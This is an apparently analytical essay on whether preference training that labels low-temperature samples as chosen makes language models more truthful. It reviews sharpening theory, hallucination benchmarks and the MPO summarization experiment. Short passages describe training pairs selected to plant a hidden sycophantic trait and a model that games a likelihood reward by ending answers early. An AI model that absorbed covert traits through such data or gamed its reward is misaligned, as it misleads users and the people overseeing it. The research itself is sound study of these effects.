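At each step, the sampler raises the probabilities of the possible next words to the power 1/T, then divides them by a normalizer Z so that they add up to one again. Each Z depends on the words already written. Sharpening the sequence distribution instead raises the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T and divides every result by the same number. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that this is the same as sampling each word at temperature T.

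In the earlier two-token example, per-token cooling to T = 0.5 lowered the probability of the best text, which begins with "It", from 0.36 to 0.30. Sequence sharpening raises it to 0.42, if "It" has only one other continuation, with probability 0.1. The results differ because per-token cooling divides by a separate normalizer for the second token, which is larger when the model is more confident about that token. This normalizer is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after "It" and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 after "The", which has two equally likely continuations.

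Karan and Du attribute this to how the methods weigh possible continuations. Per-token cooling favours a token with many possible continuations, even if each is unlikely, because it adds up their probabilities before sharpening. Sequence sharpening favours a token that leads to a few very likely continuations. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), proves that the two can disagree almost completely after only two tokens. Suppose "a" comes first with probability 1/11 and has one certain continuation, while "b" has probability 10/11 and 10,000 equally likely continuations. At T = 0.5, per-token cooling starts with "a" about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for sequence sharpening.

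For temperature-contrasted pairs, the ideal result is simple at any answer length if the rejected answers come from the reference model at T = 1 and β = 1. Q and π₀ are then the same distribution, so they cancel and leave P. Perfect training on such pairs therefore produces a model whose output distribution at T = 1 is the same as the old model's at T_low, which the developer could have obtained without training by changing the temperature setting.

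For other values of β, the ideal is neither low-temperature decoding nor sequence sharpening. In the two-token example, with pairs at T = 0.5 and T = 1, the probability of the text beginning with "It" drops from 0.36 to 0.30 at β = 1, to 0.24 at β = 0.5 and to 0.03 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1 the model almost never produces the text that was originally most probable, because sampling at T = 0.5 produced it less often than sampling at T = 1. A strong temperature contrast can therefore train a model away from its modal answer, whether or not that answer is true.

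Much of the research on sharpening concerns whole sequences. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), for example, seeks a more efficient way to sample from the sharpened sequence distribution, which it contrasts with lowering the temperature, a local change at each token. Results from such methods are indirect evidence about preference pairs labelled by temperature, because sharpening whole sequences and lowering the temperature can favour opposite answers.

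### When every chosen answer is the greedy one

Some recipes take the chosen answer from greedy decoding or beam search, so P gives all its probability to one answer. Whenever the two answers in a pair differ, that answer is the chosen one, so the ideal result at every β is a model that always gives it.

Training never gets there, because the loss keeps falling as long as the gap between the two answers grows. The outcome therefore depends on when training stops. Suppose A is the greedy answer in the three-answer example, B and C lose probability by the same factor, and β is 0.1. When the average loss on pairs of different answers has dropped from 0.69 to 0.60, A's probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.88. At a loss of 0.50, it is 0.99. A developer who watches only the loss would see a modest improvement and miss the loss of most of the variety.

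A milder form of this problem affects ordinary temperature pairs. The ideal result assumes that A and B are compared many times and that B wins 37.5 per cent of the comparisons. A real dataset may have only one pair per prompt. A network flexible enough to memorize the labels could then lower its loss on each prompt by moving towards whichever answer was sampled at the lower temperature, even if that answer was B. Won and colleagues explicitly assume that the pairs cover the possible answers and that what the model learns from them generalizes.

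Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) show in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* how much the stopping point can matter when the objective is poor. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for text that its original version gave high probability. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 63.5 per cent at the best checkpoint and 19.6 per cent at the end of training. In a larger model whose training they tracked closely, the reward rose throughout, so the fault lay in the objective rather than the optimizer.

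This happened because the model learned to stop early. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so the most probable texts tend to be short. When Mittal and colleagues scored texts of a fixed length instead, the same model finished at 60.0 per cent.

That result does not carry over directly to temperature pairs, because log(P/Q) has no automatic penalty for length. A token that the cold sampler picks more often than the hot one adds to the reward. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the likelier one has a probability of 0.988 at temperature 0.5. Choosing it adds log(0.988/0.9), or about 0.09, whereas in Mittal and colleagues' setup it would add log 0.9, or about −0.11. Temperature-labelled training will favour short answers only if the cold answers in the data are shorter.

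### What a real network may learn instead

The ideal result assumes that training can adjust each answer to each prompt independently. But a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that helps on one pair also changes its behaviour on other prompts. The model may therefore learn general features that distinguish low-temperature samples from high-temperature ones. Accuracy could be one of those features, and this is the main way the truthfulness hypothesis could be right.

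Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a network can learn the direction of a contrast. They started with a 3-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged 5.9 bold section headings, and trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. On new prompts, the trained model averaged 81.1 headings per answer. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

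No chosen answer had more than three headings, and training the model to imitate the three-heading answers lowered its average to 4.4. DPO instead taught the model a general rule, to use more headings, and the model applied it far beyond the data. If low-temperature answers are more accurate than high-temperature ones, the same process might teach a model to be more accurate than any answer in its training set. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* rules this out only to the extent that its assumptions hold, and the heading experiment shows that real networks can raise the probability of texts unlike any in the pairs.

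In a second experiment, which bears more directly on truthfulness, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own greedy answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The 8B model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 55.1 to 55.6. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2 and the TruthfulQA score to 54.6. The gains are small, but nobody judged the answers, and the preferred answers were no better than what the model could already write.

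The resemblance to temperature-labelled data is only partial. A smaller model knows less, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities contains information about what the larger one has learned. Suppose the large model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the small one gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and developers sample one answer from each. At β = 1, the ideal result gives A 0.29, B 0.62 and C 0.09. B overtakes A because the larger model rates it three times as likely as the smaller one does. Two temperatures of one model cannot reorder the answers this way, because both rank the options in any single choice in the same order.

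A contrast built only from probabilities can still teach a model more than a reader would notice in the texts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) scores existing preference pairs by how much a hidden instruction, such as an order to be extremely sycophantic, increases a model's preference for the chosen answer. It reports that DPO on the selected pairs made models show the instructed trait more strongly than DPO on a random selection did, although the prompts were unrelated to the trait. But here too the contrast has an outside source, the hidden instruction, and a temperature setting has no comparable content.

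What a network learns from temperature pairs therefore depends on how cold and hot answers differ. Cold answers may copy more from the prompt, use plainer words, run shorter and contain fewer slips, and they may also be more accurate. According to the derivation, the reward for a feature is the logarithm of how much more common it is in cold answers than in hot ones. In an invented example, 66 per cent of cold answers and 50 per cent of hot ones are true, while an odd word appears in 3 per cent of cold answers and 30 per cent of hot ones. A network that scored answers only on truth would give true answers a lead of 0.66 over false ones. One that scored them only on odd words would give answers without them a lead of 2.6. With differences like these, the network might learn to favour clean wording more strongly than truth.

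With enough data, no feature, including truth, predicts the label better than log(P/Q), which for single choices is the model's own log-probability multiplied by a constant. On a question where B is true, A is still the preferred answer in 62.5 per cent of the pairs that contrast the two, so a model that favours truth there predicts the labels worse than one that favours likelihood. A general preference for truth could survive only as an approximation, learned because it works on most questions and not yet corrected on the rest. More data and longer training should then weaken it.

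A network can also reach the exact solution through a simple change. In most language models, doubling the output layer's weights doubles every logit, which halves the temperature for all prompts. For pairs at T = 0.5 and T = 1 with β = 1, this change alone gives the exact solution. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters together and need not take this route, so the model may learn other features too. But a developer who hopes for truthfulness needs training to produce a more complicated change than this rescaling.

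Sharpening can still improve accuracy without any such preference. Won and colleagues found that a version of DPO designed to sharpen the model did better than ordinary DPO on knowledge-heavy questions. How often a model's low-temperature answers are more accurate than its high-temperature ones determines whether temperature labels would bring a similar gain, and whether a network could learn accuracy from them at all.

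## Whether low-temperature answers are truer

Answers sampled at lower temperatures are true more often on average, but the size of the difference depends mostly on how high the other temperature is. Between T = 0 and T = 1, recent experiments mostly find differences of a few percentage points or less, and the lower temperature isn't always better. Well above T = 1, accuracy collapses. These averages also include questions on which a model's most likely answer is false, and on those questions lowering the temperature makes the true answer rarer.

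### Why cooling should help

The belief that lower-temperature text is more factual comes largely from work on earlier models. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had models continue short prompts and checked the results against Wikipedia. Greedy decoding made fewer factual errors than nucleus (top-p) sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. The greedy text was also more repetitive. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that beam search gave the most faithful summaries and nucleus sampling the least. Both papers compare a search for likely text with random sampling, rather than comparing temperatures.

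The usual explanation is that random sampling sometimes picks tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 0.95, a plausible but wrong token has 0.04, and 50,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. The softmax formula gives the following probabilities.

| Temperature | Right token | Plausible rival | All other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
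| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Even at T = 2, the right token is about 2,000 times as likely as any single token in the last column, but there are 50,000 of those tokens, so their combined probability is much higher. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowers the right token's probability by about 5 percentage points, while raising it from 1 to 1.5 lowers it by 60. Real models don't spread the remaining probability evenly, so the right token's probability usually falls more gradually, but for the same reason.

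Longer answers are more likely to contain a sampling error. If every token has a 1 per cent chance of being implausible, 63 per cent of 100-token answers will contain at least one implausible token. The model then continues from that mistake, such as a wrong name or date. This may be why the older work on open-ended text found a clear advantage for greedy decoding, while tests with short answers often find little.

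Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, measured how accuracy changes with temperature for answers of at most five tokens. For each of five models and three sets of general-knowledge questions, they picked 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at T = 0, then sampled ten answers to each question at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell steadily in every case. Two small Llama models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy on some question sets, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less. Accuracy fell least for answers that were numbers and most for the names of people. The researchers suspect that names do worse because they take more tokens.

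Fastowski and colleagues kept only questions that greedy decoding answers correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent and could only fall. This left out every question on which greedy decoding is wrong and a warmer sample might be right. In the earlier three-answer test, A is true on 70 per cent of the questions and B on the rest, and the same selection would keep only the questions where A is true. Moving from greedy decoding to T = 1 lowers accuracy on those questions from 100 to 50 per cent, but raises it from 0 to 30 per cent where B is true. Overall accuracy falls from 70 to 44 per cent, about half the drop on the selected questions. Accuracy does collapse at high temperatures, but Fastowski and colleagues cannot show how much colder sampling helps on an ordinary mix of questions.

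### Between zero and one

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about long collections of documents. The tests used temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting and 172 billion tokens in all. Roig generated the documents from templates and a database of made-up facts, so the correct answers were known without human labelling. Some questions asked for a fact from a single document, and others required combining several documents. Trap questions asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the collection, or about details that a document leaves out, so any specific claim given in answer to one was fabricated.

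With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19 per cent of the trap questions at its most favourable temperature, and the median model fabricated answers to about 25 per cent. With 200,000 tokens, every model fabricated answers to at least 10 per cent.

Roig then counted which temperature did best in each of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

| Measure | T = 0 best | A higher temperature best |
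|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Finding a fact in one document | 47% | 53% |
| Avoiding fabrication | 47% | 53% |
| Combining several documents | 57% | 43% |

Roig concludes from the third row that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but the evidence is weak. The row counts combinations, not models, and compares T = 0 with the best of three warmer settings. If temperature made no difference, T = 0 would do best in 25 per cent of combinations by chance. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half of the combinations and fell steadily in the other half, T = 0 would do best in 50 per cent. A result of 47 per cent is therefore compatible with no overall trend, or even with a small advantage for T = 0. With 128,000 tokens of documents, the fabrication rate of DeepSeek V3.1, one of the few models for which the paper gives rates by temperature, rose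 from 7.71 per cent at T = 0 to 9.79 per cent at T = 1.

The differences between temperatures were also small. With 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, although it reached 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for Llama 3.1 405B. Two servers with the same hardware, running the same model at T = 0, differed by 2.4 points in fabrication rate, and the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points in accuracy.

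The one clear disadvantage of greedy decoding was that some models, given long documents, repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14 per cent of its answers at T = 0 and 2 per cent at T = 1. Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop once repetition becomes the most likely continuation. A developer who uses T = 0 samples as the chosen answers would have to filter out such text, or it would be labelled as preferred.

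Roig's test measures faithfulness to invented documents, so it is only indirect evidence about facts that a model recalls from memory. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests memory with 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. An answer is graded complete if it names every documented account and nothing incorrect, partial if it names only some of them, and failed if it names none or includes an incorrect one.

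Four models answered all the questions once at T = 0 and once at T = 1, with every other setting unchanged.

| Model | Complete, T = 1 | Complete, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 16.0% | 15.8% | 27.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.7% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.8% | 11.3% | 29.5% | 30.4% |

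The share of complete answers changed by less than half a point in every model, and no change was statistically significant. The share of failed answers is more relevant to truthfulness, because a partial answer is incomplete but not false. That share fell slightly at T = 0 in three models and rose slightly in the fourth.

The changes may be this small partly because three of the models did not sample from their full vocabulary. In the paper's standard settings, the Qwen models sample from at most the 20 most likely tokens and Gemma from 64, which excludes nearly all implausible tokens even at T = 1. But GPT-OSS-120B had no such limit, and its share of complete answers changed just as little.

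A more general reason is that a model often puts almost all of its probability on one answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at T = 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B was right all six times on 66.0 per cent of TriviaQA questions, wrong all six times on 30.6 per cent, and sometimes right and sometimes wrong on only 3.4 per cent. On Natural Questions, a harder set, its answers were mixed for 4.8 per cent of questions. Results for the other two models were similar.

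Temperature can make a large difference only on questions where the model favours one answer but gives others substantial probability. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers and is calibrated, so each answer is correct at the rate its probability implies. Sampling at T = 1 is then right 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) and greedy decoding 50 per cent, a gain of 12 points. If only one question in ten is like this and the model is nearly certain of its answer on the rest, the overall gain is about 1.2 points.

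Temperature-labelled pairs drawn from T = 0 and T = 0.5 would seldom contain exactly one true answer to a short factual question, so most would provide no training signal about truth.

### When the most likely answer is false

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built TruthfulQA to expose imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because its training makes them likely. For example, people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model that imitates human writing well will tend to repeat it. The best model they tested truthfully answered 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a human. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, as expected if they imitate people better. These models are now very old, but lowering the temperature still favours a falsehood whenever it is the most likely answer.

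In Roig's more recent study, Llama 3.1 70B could find a fact in a single document about 90 per cent of the time, yet it fabricated answers to at least 49.5 per cent of the trap questions at every temperature, including T = 0. Greedy decoding therefore produced invented answers to about half of those questions, and lowering the temperature further would not have prevented them.

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in three steps:

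1. They found questions that a model answers correctly every time, using the same six attempts as in *HACK*.
2. They asked these questions again after a short, mostly harmless introduction. In one version, the user is a child who wants help with a school project. In another, a weak student called Bob is taking a test that he only needs to pass. They recorded the model's greedy answer and kept the wrong ones.
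3. They measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer, and kept those above a threshold.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and the semantic entropy of ten further samples. For each measure, they set the certainty threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Depending on the model and the measure, 10 to 40 per cent of the errors were above the certainty threshold. They call these errors CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

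The threshold for counting an error as certain was sometimes low. For the base Mistral-7B model it was a probability of 0.5, and about 20 per cent of errors exceeded it in the version with the child. For the instruction-tuned model, about 20 per cent of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The certain errors were also fairly stable across the two introductions. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the two sets overlapped by 36 per cent (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 8 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size.

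Some of the errors are debatable. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma named Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake, but the expected answer was June Lockhart, from the original series. In *HACK*, however, Simhi and colleagues checked 40 answers that their method had marked as wrong and found only one that was essentially right.

The paper also reports more high-certainty errors at T = 0.5 than at T = 1, but the wrong answers came from greedy decoding in both cases. The two temperatures apply only to the extra samples used to compute semantic entropy for the Mistral models. Samples drawn at the lower temperature resemble each other more, so the model looks more certain of the same mistakes. Low entropy at a low temperature is therefore partly a product of the temperature and does not show that the model knows the answer.

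The clearest example is the question of who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. The instruction-tuned Mistral gave the author, "J.K. Rowling", a probability of 0.99, although it had previously answered with the publisher, Scholastic. Suppose the remaining 0.01 belongs to Scholastic, and a developer draws the chosen answer at T = 0.5 and the rejected one at T = 1. In 99 per cent of pairs the two answers will be the same, and the model will learn nothing from them. In 99 per cent of the remaining pairs, the chosen answer will be the wrong one, "J.K. Rowling".

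*HACK* is a follow-up that uses more natural prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. With these prompts, models gave wrong answers to 4 to 14 per cent of the questions they had always answered correctly before, depending on the prompt and the model. This happened even when the prompt told the model to be truthful. Llama-3.1-8B had always named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors under the natural prompts were made with high certainty, depending on the model, question set and measure. High-certainty errors therefore affect only a few per cent of the questions that a model can answer.

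To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal activations along a vector that pointed from wrong answers towards right ones. On TriviaQA this corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on questions that the models had answered correctly before, but only 5 to 7 per cent of those on questions they had always got wrong. So for at least some errors of the first kind, the model contained the right answer but greedy decoding did not produce it.

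Questions that a model always gets wrong are far more common, making up about 30 per cent of TriviaQA and 60 to 64 per cent of Natural Questions for the three models. The greedy answer to each of these questions is false, so lowering the temperature cannot help.

### What warmer samples find

Sampling at a higher temperature sometimes produces a true answer when a single low-temperature sample does not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization*, showed this with FactualBench, a set of 181,000 Chinese questions based on an online encyclopedia. They compared one low-temperature answer from the model Baichuan1 with eight answers at a higher temperature, and counted the eight as a success if at least one was right. The success rate rose from 24 to 38 per cent for questions on film and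 entertainment, from 27 to 51 per cent for biography, and from 73 to 94 per cent for medicine.

This comparison changes both the temperature and the number of attempts. In the three-answer example with B true, greedy decoding never gives the right answer, while eight samples at T = 1 have a 94 per cent chance of including it. But each of those samples has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong. The result shows that the model can produce the true answer, but it doesn't show that answers sampled at a higher temperature are more likely to be true.

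Other figures in the same paper separate the two effects better. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight high-temperature answers from Qwen2-7B for each of 500 test questions.

| Right answers out of eight | Questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 160 |
| 1 to 3 | 94 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 to 7 | 89 |
| 8 | 127 |

These counts imply that 47 per cent of the individual answers were right, and that the model got 68 per cent of the questions right at least once. On the full test set of 3,462 questions, the same model scored 56 per cent in its usual setting. The comparison is rough because the questions are not identical, but it suggests that a single high-temperature answer is less likely to be right than an ordinary one, while a set of eight is more likely to include a right answer. The paper sampled this model at a temperature of 1.4, above the range in which Roig and Pan and colleagues found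 small effects.

Sampling produced both right and wrong answers to 43 per cent of these questions, compared with 3 to 5 per cent in *HACK*. The models and questions differ, but the higher temperature probably explains much of the gap. Preference pairs need both kinds of answer. In the paper's own training data, high-temperature sampling produces varied answers, and another model chooses between them by comparing each with a reference answer, so the information about which is true comes from the reference.

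*ECKGBench* (2025), a test of knowledge about online shopping, shows the effect of temperature when the number of attempts is fixed. Qwen-7B answered each question five times at each of several low temperatures.

| Measure | T = 0.01 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers that were right | 47.2% | 46.9% |
| Questions with at least one right answer | 47.7% | 52.6% |
| Questions with all five answers right | 46.8% | 40.0% |

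Lowering the temperature from T = 0.1 to T = 0.01 hardly changed the number of right answers, because the model became more consistent in both its successes and its failures. More questions had five right answers, but more also had none (52.3 per cent, up from 47.4 per cent).

### Truer on average and truer on this question

That cancellation matters because a preference pair contains two answers to the same question. Its label is correct only if the low-temperature answer is the truer of the two, which an average over many questions cannot guarantee.

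In the three-answer test, answers sampled at T = 0.5 are true more often than answers sampled at T = 1. But when exactly one answer in a pair is true, it is the low-temperature answer only 60 per cent of the time. On questions where B is true, which are also the ones where the model most needs correcting, the figure is 42 per cent, so the label is wrong more often than right.

If low-temperature answers are truer only on average, truth still weakly predicts which answer is preferred, and a network might learn from that. Truth would be a much stronger predictor if the labels were right on every question.

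The experiment by Pan and colleagues comes closest to testing whether temperature is a valid label for truth, because each model answered the same questions at both temperatures. Their significance test uses only the questions on which one answer was complete and the other was not. On these, the colder answer was the complete one about as often as the warmer answer was, with a difference of at most five questions out of 1,094 in any of the four models. A developer who labelled these pairs by temperature would therefore pick the complete answer about half the time. Completeness is not the same as truth, and failed answers were slightly less common at T = 0, so colder answers could still have a small advantage, but these pairs would contain very little information about which answer had more of the facts right.

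Sampling the rejected answers well above T = 1 would make the label more reliable, but mostly by filling those answers with odd words. In the example with 50,000 other tokens, the plausible rival accounts for 80 per cent of the wrong tokens at T = 1, 6 per cent at T = 1.5 and less than 1 per cent at T = 2. Few pairs would then contrast a true claim with a believable false one.

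## The summarization experiment that used decoding method as the label

If the rejected answers in preference data are full of odd words, a model may learn to avoid odd words without learning anything about facts. The experiment that comes closest to testing this is MPO, published in September 2024, in which Choi and colleagues trained models to prefer their own beam search summaries to sampled ones. The trained models wrote summaries that were more faithful to their sources, in a way that lowering the temperature could not have produced. But some of the improvement may have come from copying, and Choi and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries were true.

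### Models, pairs and scores

Choi and colleagues used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B, which have 7 billion each. All three date from 2023 or earlier and are small by the standards of late 2026. The models summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and BBC articles from the XSUM dataset. Choi and colleagues first trained each model on human-written summaries, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

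The starting model summarized each new document twice. It produced the chosen summary by beam search with six beams and the rejected one by sampling at T = 5 (GPT-J) or T = 1 (Mistral and LLaMA2). This gave one preference pair per document, for about 6,450 Reddit posts or 11,300 BBC articles. DPO training ran for one epoch on these pairs, with β = 0.5.

The main measure was AlignScore, a separately trained model that rates how well a source text supports a summary, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column of the table shows results for a comparison model trained to imitate the chosen summaries without seeing the rejected ones.

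| Dataset and model | Beam, before | Beam, after MPO | Greedy, before | Greedy, after MPO | Greedy, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.21 | 91.61 | 83.54 | 86.82 | 82.04 |
| TL;DR, Mistral | 87.85 | 92.12 | 82.74 | 89.39 | 79.70 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA2 | 84.92 | 85.33 | 77.68 | 78.03 | 79.58 |
| XSUM, GPT-J | 64.01 | 65.26 | 52.66 | 54.39 | 40.71 |
| XSUM, Mistral | 66.31 | 68.58 | 60.00 | 64.57 | 61.14 |
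| XSUM, LLaMA2 | 65.80 | 67.31 | 57.57 | 60.48 | 39.86 |

MPO raised the score in every row, with both decoding methods, by 0.35 to 6.65 points. Choi and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smallest gains, those of LLaMA2 on TL;DR, could be due to chance. MPO was not always the best use of the extra documents. LLaMA2's beam search score reached 87.93 when it was trained on the human-written summaries of the same Reddit posts instead, although this training lowered the scores of GPT-J and Mistral.

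AlignScore measures whether a text is faithful to its source, not whether it is true. Summarizing also differs from answering a question from memory, because the prompt for a summary contains everything the model needs. A model could learn to stay closer to the prompt without becoming more accurate about facts it has to recall, such as the capital of Australia.

### Comparison with human preferences

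Choi and colleagues also trained GPT-J with DPO on human comparisons of TL;DR summaries. With beam search, this model had an AlignScore of 88.12, slightly below the starting model's 89.21 and well below MPO's 91.61. A model trained on human preferences with an older reinforcement learning method scored even lower, at 83.10. These results fit the paper's premise that people who compare summaries often overlook factual errors.

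MPO's results were weaker when GPT-3.5 picked the better of two summaries. It picked MPO's summary over the starting model's in 59.4 per cent of cases with beam search and 51.3 per cent with greedy decoding. Against the model trained on human preferences, MPO won 50.3 per cent with greedy decoding and 47.3 per cent with beam search. Each figure comes from more than 5,000 comparisons, so MPO's loss with beam search is unlikely to be chance. Choi and colleagues suggest that MPO's summaries may be less fluent, and note that the human-preference model was trained on many more pairs.

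Human readers preferred MPO to the human-preference model in 51 per cent of cases, but this is weak evidence of which model is better on a typical post, because Choi and colleagues selected the posts using AlignScore. They chose 50 posts on which only MPO's summary scored above 0.5 (on the metric's original scale of 0 to 1) and 50 on which only the other model's did. Ten students each compared ten pairs of summaries, and they chose MPO's 35 times in the first group and 16 times in the second. The results are more useful for measuring how often people agree with AlignScore, which these readers did in 69 of the 100 cases.

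The students also marked summaries that were inconsistent with the post. They marked only MPO's summary in 29 cases, only the human-preference model's in 36, both in 25 and neither in 10. The paper describes the human-preference model as significantly worse on this measure, but a split of 36 to 29 could easily arise by chance. The students marked more than half of MPO's summaries in this sample as inconsistent.

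### The greedy-output test

Greedy scores rose after MPO training in all six rows, with the largest gain for Mistral on TL;DR, from 82.74 to 89.39. Temperature doesn't affect greedy output, so these scores would have stayed the same if MPO had only rescaled the models' logits. Training therefore changed which tokens the models ranked highest. For this experiment, that rules out the strictest version of the entropy hypothesis, in which training changes only the effective temperature.

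Beam search is a less clean test than greedy decoding because it compares whole texts, and a change of temperature can alter their ranking. Its output could therefore change even if training only rescaled the logits. GPT-J's beam search scores from before and after training may also cover different posts. The paper lists a "response ratio", apparently the share of posts for which a model wrote any summary. With beam search, this ratio rose from 81 per cent before training to almost 100 per cent after it, while with greedy decoding it was above 99 per cent both times.

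MPO's chosen summaries came from beam search, which can find probable texts that greedy decoding misses. Training a model towards those texts will change its greedy output, even if the model learns nothing about checking facts. Pairs sampled at two temperatures contain no beam search outputs, so MPO's gains under greedy decoding don't imply that training on such pairs would also improve greedy output.

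### Imitation, copying or grounding

One explanation is that the models learned to write with greedy decoding what they used to write with beam search. Before training, beam search beat greedy decoding by 5 to 11 points. Perfect imitation would close that gap, and MPO closed part of it in most cases:

- GPT-J covered 58 per cent of the distance on TL;DR and 15 per cent on XSUM.
- LLaMA2 covered 5 per cent and 35 per cent.
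- Mistral covered 72 per cent on XSUM, and on TL;DR it went past the old beam search score, with 89.39 against 87.85.

Imitation could therefore account for five of the six greedy gains, but not for all of Mistral's gain on TL;DR. It also doesn't readily explain why beam search itself improved after training in every row.

For somebody who only wants faithful summaries, the relevant comparison is between MPO and the untrained model's beam search. Switching LLaMA2 from greedy decoding to beam search on TL;DR raised its score by 7.24 points without any training, while MPO raised its greedy score by 0.35. Where training works, its practical advantage is that the model can use greedy decoding, which is faster. The 7-billion-parameter models took an hour and a half to summarize the test documents with greedy decoding and about five hours with beam search.

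If the models were only learning to imitate beam search, training directly on the chosen summaries should have worked as well as MPO. Direct training raised the greedy AlignScore in two rows of the table and lowered it in four, twice by more than ten points, so the contrast with the rejected summaries seems to have mattered. But Choi and colleagues also report FactCC, a second automatic measure of faithfulness, for GPT-J on TL;DR. There, direct training raised the greedy score from 53.48 to 64.48, while MPO raised it only to 59.39. The case against imitation is therefore weaker than it would be on AlignScore alone.

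Copying is another possible explanation for the higher faithfulness scores. A summary that repeats sentences from its source can hardly contradict it, so a model can raise its score by paraphrasing less. Choi and colleagues repeated MPO for three rounds. In each round, the latest model produced the chosen summaries with beam search, and the original model produced the rejected ones, at T = 5, then 3, then 1. Faithfulness rose from round to round, and so did the share of text copied from the source. In one example, a Reddit user asks how people become doctors. After the third round, the model's summary opens with the post's title, "Any doctors or med students lurking?", from which a reader learns nothing about the post's content.

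The paper traces the copying to the starting models, whose beam search summaries already copied some wording from the posts. In the earlier experiment with section headings, DPO turned a difference of one heading into a general rule that extended far beyond the training data. If beam search summaries copy a little more than sampled ones, the same process could produce a model that copies more than either type of summary.

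The models might have become better at writing only what the source supports, in their own words. This explanation, grounding, would matter most for truthfulness, and the results don't rule it out. An experiment with BART, an older model that reads the whole document before it writes, suggests that the quality of the chosen summaries matters. BART scored 61.86 on XSUM before training and 66.42 after MPO. The score rose to 68.85 when Choi and colleagues took the chosen summaries from a decoder that Wan and colleagues had designed to favour faithful continuations. That decoder reached 67.78 without preference training, so better decoding alone could provide most of this improvement too. Separating grounding from copying would require comparing summaries that borrow equal amounts of text from their sources.

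### What happened when the pairs changed

Choi and colleagues also trained GPT-J on other combinations of decoding methods. The table gives the results on TL;DR. ROUGE-L measures how much wording a summary shares with the human-written one.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | (none) | 89.21 | 26.74 |
| Beam search | T = 5 | 91.61 | 26.10 |
| Greedy | T = 5 | 90.57 | 26.87 |
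| T = 5 | Beam search | 87.59 | 27.24 |
| Beam search | Greedy | 51.96 | 0.87 |

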